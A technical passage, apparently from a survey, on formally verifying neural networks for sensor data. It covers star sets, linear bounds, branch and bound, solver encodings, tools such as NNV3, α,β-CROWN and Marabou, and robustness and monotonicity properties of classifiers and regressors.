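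The minimum and maximum of an output over a real star set are found with linear programs, which minimise or maximise a linear formula under linear constraints. A regression network with one output needs two programs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. For a classifier, the verifier should minimise the difference between the winning score and each rival score. For example, if the winning score is 2 + a and a rival score is 1 + a, with |a| up to 1, their ranges overlap between 1 and 2, but the winning score is always higher by 1.

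### Linear bounds without linear programs

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) get much of the same precision without solving any linear programs. They bound each unit's value from below and above with two linear formulas. For an unstable ReLU, the upper formula is the upper edge of the triangle. The lower formula is a single line λz, with slope λ between 0 and 1, whereas a star keeps both of the triangle's lower edges.

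To bound an output from above, the verifier works backwards from the formula for that output. It replaces each ReLU value with its upper formula if the coefficient is positive and its lower formula if the coefficient is negative. It then writes each convolution output in terms of the values under the kernel, and repeats these two steps until only the window's readings remain. Next, it adds up the coefficients of each reading, so that effects with opposite signs cancel. Finally, it sets each reading to whichever end of its range gives the highest result. For a lower bound, it swaps the upper and lower formulas.

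In the example with |a| up to 1.5, the upper bound is 3.5, as with the star. The lower bound depends on the slope λ. With λ = 1, it is (1 + a) + (2 − a) = 3, which is the true minimum. With λ = 0, it is 2 − a, which can be as low as 0.5. DeepPoly uses λ = 1 when u is larger than −l and λ = 0 otherwise, because this encloses the smaller area. In this example it uses λ = 1, which gives the tighter bound.

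No fixed rule for choosing the slope of the ReLU's lower bound always gives the tightest output bound. For the output ReLU(1 + a) − a/2, slope 1 gives a lower bound of 0.25 and slope 0 gives −0.75, while slope ½ gives 0.5, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN, a successor of CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient descent until the bound stops improving. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time.

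### Several unstable units

Both methods gave the exact range when one reading was uncertain. If each of the four readings can independently be wrong by up to 1.5, all three ReLUs become unstable, with input ranges of −2 to 4, −1 to 5 and −4 to 2. The star then has seven variables, four for the readings and three for the ReLUs.

| Uncertain readings | True range | Intervals | Linear bounds (DeepPoly's slopes) | Star with triangles |
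|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, by up to 0.5 | 3 | 2 to 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Second, by up to 1.5 | 3 to 3.5 | 0.5 to 6 | 3 to 3.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| All four, by up to 1.5 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 11 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |

The upper limit of 8 comes from lowering the first two readings by 1.5 and raising the last two by 1.5. The ReLU inputs are then 1, 5 and −1, so the correct outputs are 1, 5 and 0, which sum to 6. The triangles allow outputs of up to 2, 5 and 1, which sum to 8.

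In a deep network these errors also compound, because a loose bound in one layer widens the ranges in the next, which makes more units unstable and their triangles larger. If the requirement in the example were an output of at most 7, the verifier would have to return "unknown". The bound of 8 is too high to prove the requirement, and running the network on the signal that produced the 8 gives only 6, so that signal is not a counterexample.

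Experiments on images rank the methods the same way by precision. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* compared stars with DeepPoly and with zonotopes, which resemble stars but allow no constraints on the weights beyond a range for each. The test used 100 images of handwritten digits in which bright pixels, about 25 per image in the hardest setting, could turn almost black. In that setting, with the largest disturbance, stars verified 71 images on a small network and DeepPoly verified 65. On a medium network, stars verified 88 and DeepPoly 38. Zonotopes verified none on any network. These results date from 2020, and the team that developed the star method reimplemented both competitors, so the runtimes in particular may not reflect the original tools. The gap in precision is plausible because DeepPoly keeps only one of the triangle's two lower edges and chooses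 it without regard to later layers.

### Max pooling

Max pooling also has separate cases, depending on which input is largest. In the example, pooling the first two convolution outputs gives the larger of 1 + a and 2 − a. If |a| is at most 0.5, 2 − a is never the smaller of the two, so the verifier can drop 1 + a. If |a| can be as large as 1.5, either output can be larger.

The ImageStar method introduces a new variable that must be at least as large as each candidate and no larger than the highest value any of them can reach, here 3.5. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPM*, rewrite the maximum as a ReLU:

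max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

The triangle then applies to x − y, which is 2a − 1 and ranges from −4 to 2. Its upper edge limits the pooled value to at most 3 − a/3. At a = 1.5 this bound is 2.5, the true value, whereas the constant bound is 3.5. For larger groups, the rewriting compares the candidates one after another, with one ReLU per comparison.

Earlier linear-bound tools did not handle max pooling well. On a small image network with max pooling and a noise limit of 0.0024, Bai and colleagues found that DeepPoly proved only 25% of the test images robust. On a larger network with 2.5 million parameters, DeepPoly took three days to check 100 images. They report that their own method was up to 20 times faster and, in some settings, proved a much larger share of images robust. Average pooling or a stride is simpler for a sensor network that has to be verified, because both are linear.

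### What makes a proof expensive

The number of uncertain readings hardly affects the computation needed to propagate intervals. A star set has a separate direction for every independent error, and each direction is a vector as large as the layer's output. Every unstable unit then increases the number of directions.

The first convolution in the CERN network has 161,280 outputs. If every reading in the window is uncertain and a tenth of the ReLUs are unstable, the star gains 16,128 variables and 48,384 constraints, in addition to its original 1,260 variables. After the second convolution, the star has 17,388 directions, one per variable, with 100,800 entries each. Storing all 1.75 billion or so entries at double precision takes 14 gigabytes. Most of them are zero because each ReLU output affects only the few time steps within the next kernel's reach, so a tool that uses sparse storage needs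 much less memory.

Solving linear programs takes most of the time. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* estimates that, at 0.01 seconds per program, finding the exact range of every value in one large image layer would take about ten hours. At the same speed, solving two programs for each of the CERN network's 262,080 ReLU values would take almost an hour and a half per window, and programs with thousands of variables are usually slower. NNV therefore starts with rough ranges computed only from the limits of the individual weights. These ranges show that most units are stable, and NNV solves linear programs only for the rest.

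It can also skip some of the remaining programs to save time, but it may then prove less. Tumlin and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu, a set of small fully connected networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. For one property, the average time fell from 0.69 to 0.30 seconds, but the number of proofs fell from 10 to 1 out of 20.

A larger noise limit increases the computation needed even when the number of uncertain readings stays the same, because more ReLUs become unstable. Tumlin and colleagues tested an image network at four noise limits with a star method and with an implementation of DeepPoly. Both methods verified all 25 test images at every limit. As the limit grew eightfold, the star method's runtime rose from 6 to 35 seconds, while DeepPoly's stayed at about 10. Runtime also rose for the battery network of Pal and colleagues, from 36 seconds per window at 1% noise on all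 readings to 92 seconds at 5%.

Linear bounds have a different weakness. They take much longer to compute when layers are wider. To identify unstable ReLUs, the verifier must compute a range for every unit, and each range requires a separate pass back to the input. For a closely related method, Bai and colleagues give a running time proportional to W²N, where W is the width of the widest layer and N is the number of units. Doubling the width of every layer doubles both W and N, so the computation takes about eight times as long. In a plain 1D convolution, the passes can be shorter because each unit depends only on the readings in its receptive field.

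The number of parameters is a poor predictor of verification time. The ImageStar method verified VGG16, an image classifier with well over 100 million parameters, in about a minute. The input set was a tiny segment of the line from an ordinary image to an adversarial one, with a single free variable, so few ReLU inputs could change sign. A network for sensor data that is a thousand times smaller can take longer to verify if every reading in a long window is noisy.

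### Windows of different lengths

NNV's 1D convolution does not need a fixed window length. In *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Pal (2024) describes how earlier work with NNV cut a series into fixed-length windows and gave them to the tool as images. She added a sequence input layer and stars whose tables can have any number of columns.

Whether a network can accept different lengths depends on its other layers. ReLU and batch normalisation work for any length, because ReLU treats each value separately and batch normalisation applies the same rescaling at every time step. In the networks that Pal and colleagues verified, the fully connected layer also works for any length, because it multiplies each time step's values by the same matrix. These networks return one estimate per time step, and the user reads the last one. A fully connected layer that takes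 the whole flattened window as input works for only one length, because its matrix has a fixed number of columns. Global average pooling before that layer removes the restriction, because it returns one number per channel for any window length.

Pal and colleagues require a convolution to keep the length of its input unchanged. They write that the steps added by dilation must equal those removed by the kernel, but in the standard formula dilation only shortens the output, and padding restores the lost steps. The requirement is also stricter than necessary when later layers accept any length, since those layers can still process the output of a convolution that turns 300 steps into 298.

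The network and the tool accept inputs of any length, but a proof covers only the length of the star that the verifier used. In the example with |a| up to 0.5, the output for the full window is exactly 3, so a verifier can prove that it is at least 2.9. If the recording starts one step later, the window is 2 + a, 4, 3 and the convolution outputs are 2 − a and −1. The sum after the ReLU is between 1.5 and 2.5, so the property fails for every a, even though the kernel, the uncertain reading and the noise limit are the same.

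Global average pooling also makes the output depend on the window's length. It divides by the number of time steps, so a glitch that affects a few steps counts about twice as much in a window half as long. Zero padding makes outputs near the edges depend on when the window starts, because a different start time puts different readings next to the zeros.

One exception is a causal network with a receptive field of r steps, when only its last output matters. Readings from before the last r steps cannot affect that output, so a proof for a window of r steps also covers every longer window that ends with the same r readings and permitted errors. It does not cover shorter windows, where padding replaces some of those readings.

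In the general case, the verifier has to treat each length separately. VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary* describes how the latest version does this for what it calls time-dependent networks. The user gives a shortest and a longest length, and the tool computes the reachable set for every length in that range and takes the union of these sets. The property holds if it holds for every set in the union. Covering all lengths from 30 to 300 steps takes 271 computations, and those for the longest inputs have the most variables. For a convolutional network, a user could get the same guarantee by running any ordinary verifier once for each length.

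The feature grew out of work on recurrent networks, where sequence length causes an additional problem. VeriVITAL's tutorial *Recurrent Neural Networks* warns that more results are "unknown" as sequences get longer, because the over-approximation accumulates. A recurrent network applies its nonlinear functions again at every step, so errors can build up along the whole sequence. A longer window also adds uncertain readings to a convolutional network's input, but each value still passes through the same number of layers.

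### NNV3 on time series and video

NNV3, which Tumlin and colleagues presented in 2026, mainly combines methods that Vanderbilt researchers had developed as separate prototypes. According to VeriVITAL's *Supported Architectures & Layers*, it handles 1D convolutions with stride, padding and dilation, as well as global average pooling over time. The page doesn't list 1D max pooling, so a user who needs it would have to lay the series out as an image one pixel high and use the 2D version. The same page lists NNV3 as the only one of 14 tools that supports time-dependent networks, but this refers to the automatic union over lengths, and many of the other tools can verify a CNN with a fixed window.

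The evaluation of NNV3 includes no test with windows of varying length, and Pal and colleagues used only 30-step windows in their verification experiments. The algebra behind the method is sound, but neither work measured how runtime and proof rate change with window length.

The only new time-series results for NNV3 come from the fixed-window Collins benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft components. NNV3 proved 10 of the 62 properties, found violations of 47 and left 5 undecided, in 0.29 seconds on average. An over-approximation cannot establish a violation by itself. According to VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods*, NNV first runs the network on random signals from the input set and computes the reachable set only if none of them violates the property.

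Tumlin and colleagues ran the same problems through a MathWorks library, using its interval bounds. The library also proved 10 properties, found 47 violations and left 5 undecided, taking 0.65 seconds on average. Stars proved no more of these properties than intervals did, but only 15 of the 62 were not already known to be false, so any difference would have been small. On two ACAS Xu properties, each tested on 20 networks, intervals proved no cases, while stars proved 10 for the first property and 9 for the second. On 30 harder problems with image CNNs, neither tool proved any, and NNV3 reached the 15-minute time limit on 6 of them. For a small sensor network, it makes sense to try intervals first and use stars for whatever remains undecided.

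For video, NNV3 applies the star algebra to 3D convolutions and 3D average pooling. The test used ten four-frame videos and noise limits of 1, 2 and 3 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Three videos stayed undecided at every noise limit. The average time was far below the 30-minute limit per video. Tumlin and colleagues attribute the undecided cases to over-approximation, so more time would not settle them unless the tool also divided the input set or split the unstable ReLUs.

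## Settling undecided cases with solvers and case splitting

In the four-reading example with every reading uncertain by up to 1.5, the output never exceeds 6, but star sets and linear bounds gave an upper limit of 8 and so could not prove a limit of 7. More computing time does not help, because the gap comes from approximating ReLUs with triangles. The verifier has to treat the two cases of a ReLU separately to close it. It can either pass an exact description of the network to a general-purpose solver or split the cases itself.

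### Exact descriptions of a ReLU

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula about numbers and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. For verification, the formula describes a counterexample. In the example, with readings x, convolution outputs z and ReLU outputs y, all of these lines must hold at once:

```
-0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 2.5,  0.5 ≤ x2 ≤ 3.5,  2.5 ≤ x3 ≤ 5.5,  1.5 ≤ x4 ≤ 4.5
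z1 = x2 - x1,  z2 = x3 - x2,  z3 = x4 - x3
(z1 ≤ 0 and y1 = 0) or (z1 ≥ 0 and y1 = z1), likewise for 2 and 3
y1 + y2 + y3 > 7
```

No values satisfy all four lines, so the limit of 7 holds. If the limit were 5, the solver could return the readings −0.5, 0.5, 5.5 and 4, which give an output of 6.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains why ordinary SMT solvers struggle with such formulas. One part of the solver picks a case for each "or", and another checks the resulting linear constraints with the Simplex algorithm. In the worst case, the solver must check every combination of cases. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that delays these choices. It keeps a value for every variable, lets some y and z values be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs them one ReLU at a time, splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs are not enough. This let it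 handle the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which were about ten times larger than the networks earlier tools could analyse. Marabou, a later tool from the same line of work, appears in several of the studies below.

A mixed-integer program expresses the same choice with a switch d that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives these constraints:

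```
y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u·d
y ≤ z - l·(1 - d)
d = 0 or d = 1
```

With d = 0, the first and third lines force y to be 0. With d = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The solver then maximises the network's output, and in the example it would return exactly 6.

If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle from the previous section. A mixed-integer solver can therefore start from the triangle's bound and improve it by fixing switches. Stable ReLUs need no switch, so tight bounds l and u reduce the number of cases before the search begins.

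Good values for l and u also make the starting bound tighter. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares this encoding with an older one that replaces both −l and u with the larger of the two, M. For the first ReLU in the example, l is −2 and u is 4. At z = 0, when d is relaxed, the encoding with separate limits allows y to reach 1.33, while the one with M = 4 allows 2. Both are exact once d is 0 or 1, but the looser one may need more splits to reach that point. *SART* (2026) still uses the single M.

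### Branch and bound

*A Unified View* and its longer successor, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), treat Reluplex and mixed-integer solvers as versions of one algorithm, branch and bound:

1. Start with one open problem, which covers the whole input set.
2. Take an open problem and compute an output bound for it.
3. If the bound proves the property, close the problem. If the search turns up a signal that breaks the property in the real network, stop and report a counterexample.
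4. Otherwise, split the problem in two and add both parts to the open problems. The split can fix one unstable ReLU to each of its cases, or halve the range of one input.
5. If no open problems remain, the property holds.

The choice of split makes a large difference. This table shows the upper bound on the example's output after one split, with triangles for the other two ReLUs:

| ReLU split | Bound if its input is at least 0 | Bound if its input is at most 0 |
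|---|---|---|
| First | 7.5 | 6 |
| Second | 8 | 6 |
| Third | 6.5 | 7 |

Splitting on the third ReLU proves the limit of 7 with no further splits. Splitting on the first leaves one half undecided, and splitting that half on the third ReLU settles it, with bounds of 6.5 and 6. Splitting on the second leaves the bound at 8 in one half, because the signal that reaches 8 puts that ReLU's input at 5, the end of its range, where the triangle relaxation is exact.

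A verifier cannot try every split in a large network, so it estimates which one will tighten the bound most. It can stop at any time and keep the worst bound among the open and closed problems. For instance, after splitting only the first ReLU, it has proved that the output is at most 7.5.

A verifier can also split the range of an input. Halving the range of the third reading and recomputing the ReLU ranges gives bounds of 6.83 and 7.33, so one half needs another split. Input splits help indirectly by making ReLUs stable, as happened to the second ReLU in that half. They suit networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. Halving the range of every reading in a CERN window once would produce 2¹²⁶⁰ pieces. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

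Splitting ReLUs also guarantees that the search ends. Once every unstable ReLU is fixed to one case, the network is linear within each subproblem, and a linear program gives the exact answer. Input splitting alone does not guarantee this, because if the true maximum equals the required limit, the input pieces around that maximum can keep shrinking without the bound ever reaching the limit.

### Why shared weights leave the cases separate

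With n unstable ReLUs, branch and bound may have to examine 2ⁿ combinations. Better strategies usually avoid most of them, but probably no method is fast on every network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether some allowed input produces a given kind of output is NP-complete, even for networks with a single hidden layer and simple specifications. A verifier must solve this problem when it looks for a counterexample. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and none is known. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the hardness remains when every unit is a ReLU.

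The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and a solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(B − A − C) is 1 when this example clause is false and 0 otherwise. The sum of one such unit per clause is 0 only if the values solve the puzzle. Further units reject inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the network can output 0 could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

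This hardness result also covers CNNs, because a fully connected layer is a convolution whose kernel is as long as the window, with one output channel per unit. A typical CNN with short kernels may be easier to verify than the worst case, but no polynomial-time method can verify all CNNs by using their convolutional structure alone, unless P = NP.

Sharing weights reduces the number of parameters but not the number of ReLU inputs. The kernel is applied to different readings at each position, so one ReLU can be active while its neighbour is not. In the example, all three ReLUs follow the same kernel, yet six of the eight combinations of cases can occur. The other two would need the signal to fall twice in a row at the start, which is impossible because the first reading is at most 2.5 and the third is at least 2.5. The overlap between positions rules out these two combinations, not the equality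 of the weights, and a linear program can detect that they are impossible.

### α,β-CROWN

Solving a linear program for every subproblem is slow. Linear bounds of the CROWN type are much faster, but in their plain form they cannot make full use of a split. In the example where only the second reading is uncertain, it changes by an amount a between −1.5 and 1.5. If the first ReLU is inactive, then 1 + a ≤ 0, and the network's output is 2 − a. The plain method replaces the ReLU with 0 but still allows a = 1.5, so it gives a lower bound of 0.5. The split requires a ≤ −1, so the output is actually at least 3.

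Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, brought the condition into the bound with a multiplier β, which can be any number from 0 upwards. Because 1 + a is never positive in this case,

2 − a ≥ 2 − a + β(1 + a)

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 3, the exact minimum, for every a. Every permitted β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune β by gradient steps, together with the slopes α from the previous section. A graphics processor can do this for many subproblems at once. On robustness benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found this method up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

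The tool built on this method, α,β-CROWN, is the leading current example. It won the 2026 competition by deciding 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It now also uses cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations of cases, and a version of branch and bound for other nonlinear functions. For small networks, it can instead pass the mixed-integer encoding to a solver, along with the tight values of l and u it has computed. It computes bounds through convolutions directly, so users do not have to convert a CNN to a fully connected network first.

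### Removing convolutional connections

That rewriting was a common obstacle for earlier solvers, and it motivated CNN-Abs, a tool that simplifies a network before passing it to Marabou. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) describes the method. CNN-Abs first computes a range for each unit in a late convolutional or pooling layer. It then cuts the connections leading into those units and treats them as new inputs, each free to take any value in its range. It can also remove earlier units that no longer affect the output. A CNN has many of these because each unit connects to only a small part of the layer before it.

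The smaller network can produce every output that the original can, and usually more. If it satisfies the property, so does the original. If the solver finds a counterexample, CNN-Abs runs that input through the original network. If the original also violates the property, the property does not hold. Otherwise, CNN-Abs restores some of the connections and tries again, repeating this until the whole network is restored if necessary, so the method remains sound and complete.

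In the example with the second reading uncertain by 0.5, cutting the connections into the first two ReLUs would leave one free value between 0.5 and 1.5 and another between 1.5 and 2.5. This is enough to prove that the output is at most 5, but not that it is at most 3.5, because the free values can add up to 4 even though the real output is always 3. To prove the lower limit, CNN-Abs would have to restore the connections.

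Ostrovsky and colleagues evaluated three CNNs for handwritten digits, with about 2,700 to 4,600 units each, on 100 images at three noise limits. Each of the 900 queries tested only whether noise could make the network choose the digit it had ranked second, with a one-hour limit. On the queries that Marabou solved both with and without CNN-Abs, CNN-Abs reduced the average runtime by 15.7% and the median by 24.6%. Marabou also solved 13% more queries with CNN-Abs. Almost all of the benefit came from queries where the property held. When a counterexample existed, the tool often had to restore the full network, and Ostrovsky and colleagues concluded that restoring connections gradually was ineffective.

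They did not test signals. The same cutting would work on a 1D convolution, because its units also read only a few neighbouring time steps, but the saving there is unknown. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) takes a different approach, which Ostrovsky and colleagues had already discussed in 2022. It divides the network into a convolutional part and a fully connected part, and verifies properties of the values that pass between them. For a network that reads sensor data, one would still have to show which of those values the permitted signals can produce.

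### A satellite fault detector

Marabou's best-documented use on time-series data avoids the scaling problem because the networks are tiny. In a study of satellite reaction wheels, Longuet and colleagues verified two fully connected networks, not CNNs, each with one hidden layer of ten ReLUs. Each network uses a histogram of changes in friction to classify one type of fault as absent or present at one of three levels of urgency. For each recorded signal, Marabou searched for a histogram within the permitted limits that would receive one of the three other labels. Ten ReLUs, each either active or inactive, have at most 1,024 combinations of states, and the solver always reached a verdict.

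The share of cases proved locally robust under the disturbances listed earlier depended strongly on the type of noise. At similar signal-to-noise ratios, both networks were much more robust to uniform noise than to Gaussian or Poisson noise. Under the strongest Poisson noise, Marabou found a histogram that would hide the fault for up to 100% of the faulty signals. Scaling the amplitude often changed the urgency level but hid the fault much less often. Hiding the fault is the more serious error for an operator who mainly needs to know that something is wrong.

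These proofs cover only a box around sampled histograms. Longuet and colleagues also proved a property that does not rely on sampled disturbances. They found simple conditions on a histogram, such as limits on each bar and on a weighted sum of the bars, that guarantee its label, so any disturbed signal whose histogram meets the conditions keeps its label. For the most urgent level of one fault type, the conditions covered every correctly classified histogram in their data. The conditions left out 11% of such histograms for the least urgent level and 1.3% for "no fault". Longuet and colleagues found no such conditions for the middle level or for any level of the second fault type.

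### Changing the network to make proofs easier

CNNs for medical signals are much larger than these networks. One response is to change the network instead of improving the verifier. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, a method first posted in 2023, start from a trained network and replace its weights, one layer at a time, with a sparser set. For each layer they solve a linear program that minimises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and biases, which pushes many of them to zero. The program has to respect several conditions on a set of validation signals:

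- Every signal keeps its class.
- Every ReLU stays in the same case as before, active or inactive.
- Every value in the layer stays within a tolerance of its old value.

In the medical experiments the tolerance was zero, so the altered network computes the same results as the original on the validation signals, but it may differ on any other signal.

Sparser weights help because smaller absolute weights narrow the ranges of values that reach the ReLUs, so fewer ReLUs are unstable. Baninajjar and colleagues tested this idea on CNNs that detect epileptic seizures from brain signals (EEG) and irregular heartbeats from heart signals (ECG). They trained a separate network for each patient and checked local robustness, with independent noise on every input.

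| | Seizures (EEG) | Irregular heartbeats (ECG) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 23 | 14 |
| Inputs | 2,048 | 320 |
| Convolutional layers | 3 kernels of length 100, then 5 of length 200, with max pooling | 3 kernels of length 64 |
| Largest noise limit tested | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Mean accuracy before | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| Mean accuracy after | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Increase in windows proved, DeepPoly | up to 9 times | up to 34 times |
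| Increase in windows proved, SafeDeep | up to 24 times | up to 30 times |

DeepPoly and SafeDeep are incomplete verifiers. SafeDeep refines its over-approximation step by step and is slower than DeepPoly. The reported runtimes are for image networks, where the altered networks took as little as a third of the original time.

The large factors need careful reading, because a ratio grows very large when the verifier proves almost nothing on the original network. The headline figure for images, 76 times, comes from a network on which DeepPoly proved one of 200 images (0.5%) before the change and 76 (38%) after it. On another network, at a noise limit where the verifier already proved 90.5% of images, the change raised the share to only 92.5%. For the medical signals, Baninajjar and colleagues plot the shares as averages over patients, and the factors in the table are the largest across the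 noise limits.

Simple pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, left the network slightly more accurate on the seizure data, at 84.1%, but the verifiers proved as few as a tenth as many windows. When Baninajjar and colleagues pruned as many weights as their own method removes, accuracy fell to 68.4%.

Small validation sets may partly explain the loss of 3.2 percentage points in seizure detection. The smallest patient record has 44 samples, and a fifth of them, about nine, are used for validation. Nine signals put few constraints on a network with 2,048 inputs. Baninajjar and colleagues note that accuracy can drop when the validation set is small for the size of the network, and that a larger set improves it.

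### What a proof about an altered network is worth

The proof covers only the altered network, even when the original gives the same answers on all the validation signals. For the proof to apply to a device, the manufacturer has to run the altered network in it, accept some loss of accuracy, and validate the changed medical product.

Baninajjar and colleagues provide good evidence of this gap in a separate test on images. They ran Marabou on a fully connected network of 100 ReLUs and on its altered version, allowing ten minutes per case. Each of the 1,800 cases paired an image with one wrong digit.

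| | Altered: robust | Altered: not robust | Altered: timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: robust | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Original: not robust | 269 | 275 | 261 |
| Original: timeout | 927 | 0 | 27 |

Marabou proved 1,237 cases for the altered network, compared with 41 for the original. In 269 of those 1,237 cases, it also found a genuine counterexample for the original, so applying the altered network's proofs to the original would be wrong at least 22% of the time. The altered network is more robust in those 269 cases, so the change does more than help the verifier. The test involved no convolutions or signals, and more than three quarters of the cases timed out on larger fully connected networks.

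Training a network for verification from the start makes clear which network the proof covers, but it lowers accuracy and does not remove the scaling problem. Ladner and colleagues describe six image CNNs trained this way. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided. Widening one network raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but it also raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3% and lowered certified accuracy from 66.0% to 60.3%.

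If a change left the network's function exactly the same, a proof for either version would hold for the other. Such changes can also make a network harder to verify, as they do in the competition benchmark ReluSplitter. The method of Baninajjar and colleagues does not guarantee that the function stays the same outside the validation signals.

They later developed a way to compare two networks over a whole set of inputs. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, say that one network implies another on an input set if the second is correct on every signal in the set on which the first is correct. Neither network has to be robust. To prove it, they feed the same uncertain signal into both networks and compute a lower bound on

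(s₂(c) − s₂(j)) − (s₁(c) − s₁(j))

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two networks, c is the correct class and j is any other class. If the bound is never negative, the second network's margin is always at least as large as the first's, and the implication holds. The bound comes from a linear program with triangles for the ReLUs, so a failed proof leaves the question open.

Analysing both networks together gives a narrower range for the difference between their outputs, because their errors rise and fall together. If the margins are 2 + a and 2.5 + a, with a between −1 and 1, the second is always larger by 0.5. Treated separately, the margins range from 1 to 3 and from 1.5 to 3.5, which would allow the second to be smaller by as much as 1.5. On image networks, the joint analysis narrowed the computed range by 7% to 99%, depending on the type of compression and the noise.

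Baninajjar and colleagues' experiments included the seizure and heartbeat CNNs, with noise limits of up to 0.002 and 0.4 respectively. They compared the original networks with versions that were pruned, stored at lower precision, distilled into a smaller network or altered to ease verification. For a wearable device, it is useful to prove that the compressed network is correct whenever the original is. The linear program proved this less often than the converse for pruned and lower-precision networks, about equally often for verification-friendly networks, and more often for distilled heartbeat networks. In all these comparisons, the number of proofs fell as the noise limit grew.

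A low share does not necessarily mean that compression causes wrong decisions, because the condition requires the margin not to shrink, which is stricter than requiring the right class. If compression halved all of a network's scores, the network would make the same decisions but fail the test wherever the original is correct. Baninajjar and colleagues point out that their program can test the implication alone by adding a positive margin in the first network as a constraint.

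Local implication could also extend a proof from the altered network to the original. If the altered network is correct for every signal in a set, and it implies the original on that set, then the original is correct there too. Baninajjar and colleagues report robustness and implication in separate studies, so their figures do not show for how many medical windows both proofs succeed. Proving implication also requires analyzing the original network, with all its unstable ReLUs.

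## Certifying numerical predictions: output ranges and monotonicity

The seizure, heartbeat and satellite networks classify their inputs, and a small disturbance to the input usually does not change the class. A network that estimates a battery's charge or an engine's remaining life returns a number, and almost any disturbance changes it a little. Someone must decide which changes are acceptable before a verifier can prove anything about such a network.

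### Properties of a numerical estimate

The most common requirement is the tolerance band from the first section: y − ε ≤ f(x′) ≤ y + ε for every x′ in X, the set of disturbed versions of a recorded window. The band tests only stability if y is the network's estimate for the undisturbed window, but it also tests accuracy if y is the true value. The band can be asymmetric. Replacing a bearing 20 flights too late risks a failure, which is worse than the money wasted by replacing it 20 flights too early, so a band from y − 20 to y + 5 may make more sense than y ± 10.

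A range requirement needs no recorded window. It gives every reading a lower limit a and an upper limit b, and states what the output must be in that region:

for every x with a(c, t) ≤ x(c, t) ≤ b(c, t): L ≤ f(x) ≤ U

An engineer could require that the estimate stay below 50 cycles whenever vibration is high throughout the window. The input region covered by this requirement is often much larger than a noise box, and it can contain combinations of readings that no real bearing produces.

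To check either property, a verifier needs only a lower and an upper bound on one output. If the computed range does not overlap the permitted range, every signal in the set, including the undisturbed one, violates the property.

Monotonicity is about direction. If a sensor reading gets worse and nothing else changes, the estimated life must not go up:

for all x and x′ in X with x ≼ x′: f(x′) ≤ f(x)

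Here x ≼ x′ means that the chosen readings are at least as bad in x′ as in x, and all other readings are equal. Monotonicity is one of the few properties of the right answer that an engineer can state with confidence without knowing the answer.

### Why monotonicity compares two runs

The monotonicity property compares f's outputs on two inputs, both of which can vary, so a counterexample is a pair of signals. Estimates of 95 and 90 cycles may each be acceptable on their own, but they violate the property if the worse signal gets the 95.

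A simpler version of the monotonicity check fixes x as a recorded window, so f(x) is a known number and the verifier only has to prove that f(x′) stays at or below it for every worse x′ in the set. This requires only an ordinary upper bound on one run of the network, but it proves less. For example, the estimate might be 100 cycles for the recorded window, fall to 90 as vibration rises, and climb back to 95 as vibration rises further. The simpler version holds because the estimate never exceeds 100, but the full property fails because the estimate increases from 90 to 95 as vibration gets worse.

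Pal and colleagues define local monotonicity for a network with one input channel, but their formula has its quantifiers in the wrong order. It requires that for every x′ there is some δ such that, if x′ lies between x and x + δ, then f(x′) ≤ f(x). Every function satisfies this, because for any x′ above x one can pick a positive δ smaller than x′ − x, which puts x′ outside the interval. They must have meant that a single positive δ works for every x′.

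The four-reading example from the earlier sections shows why the full property is hard to prove. The series is 1, 2, 4, 3, the network adds up the rises, and the second reading is uncertain by an amount a between −1.5 and 1.5. The output is

f(a) = ReLU(1 + a) + 2 − a

The output falls from 3.5 to 3 as a goes from −1.5 to −1 and then stays at 3, so raising the second reading never raises the output in this range. But a verifier that bounds the two runs separately gets an output range of 3 to 3.5 for each, so it can't rule out the second output exceeding the first by as much as 0.5. Better bounds on each run would not help, because these ranges are already exact.

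The verifier has to bound f(a′) − f(a) for a′ ≥ a in a single calculation that covers both runs. With a separate triangle around each run's ReLU, the upper bound is still about 0.42. It occurs at a = a′ = −1, where the two runs are identical and the true difference is zero, because the separate triangles don't require equal inputs to give equal ReLU outputs. Splitting both ReLUs into their active and inactive cases brings the bound down to 0. Adding the constraint that the two ReLU outputs differ by at most a′ − a also brings it down to 0. This constraint is valid because a ReLU's output never rises by more than its input.

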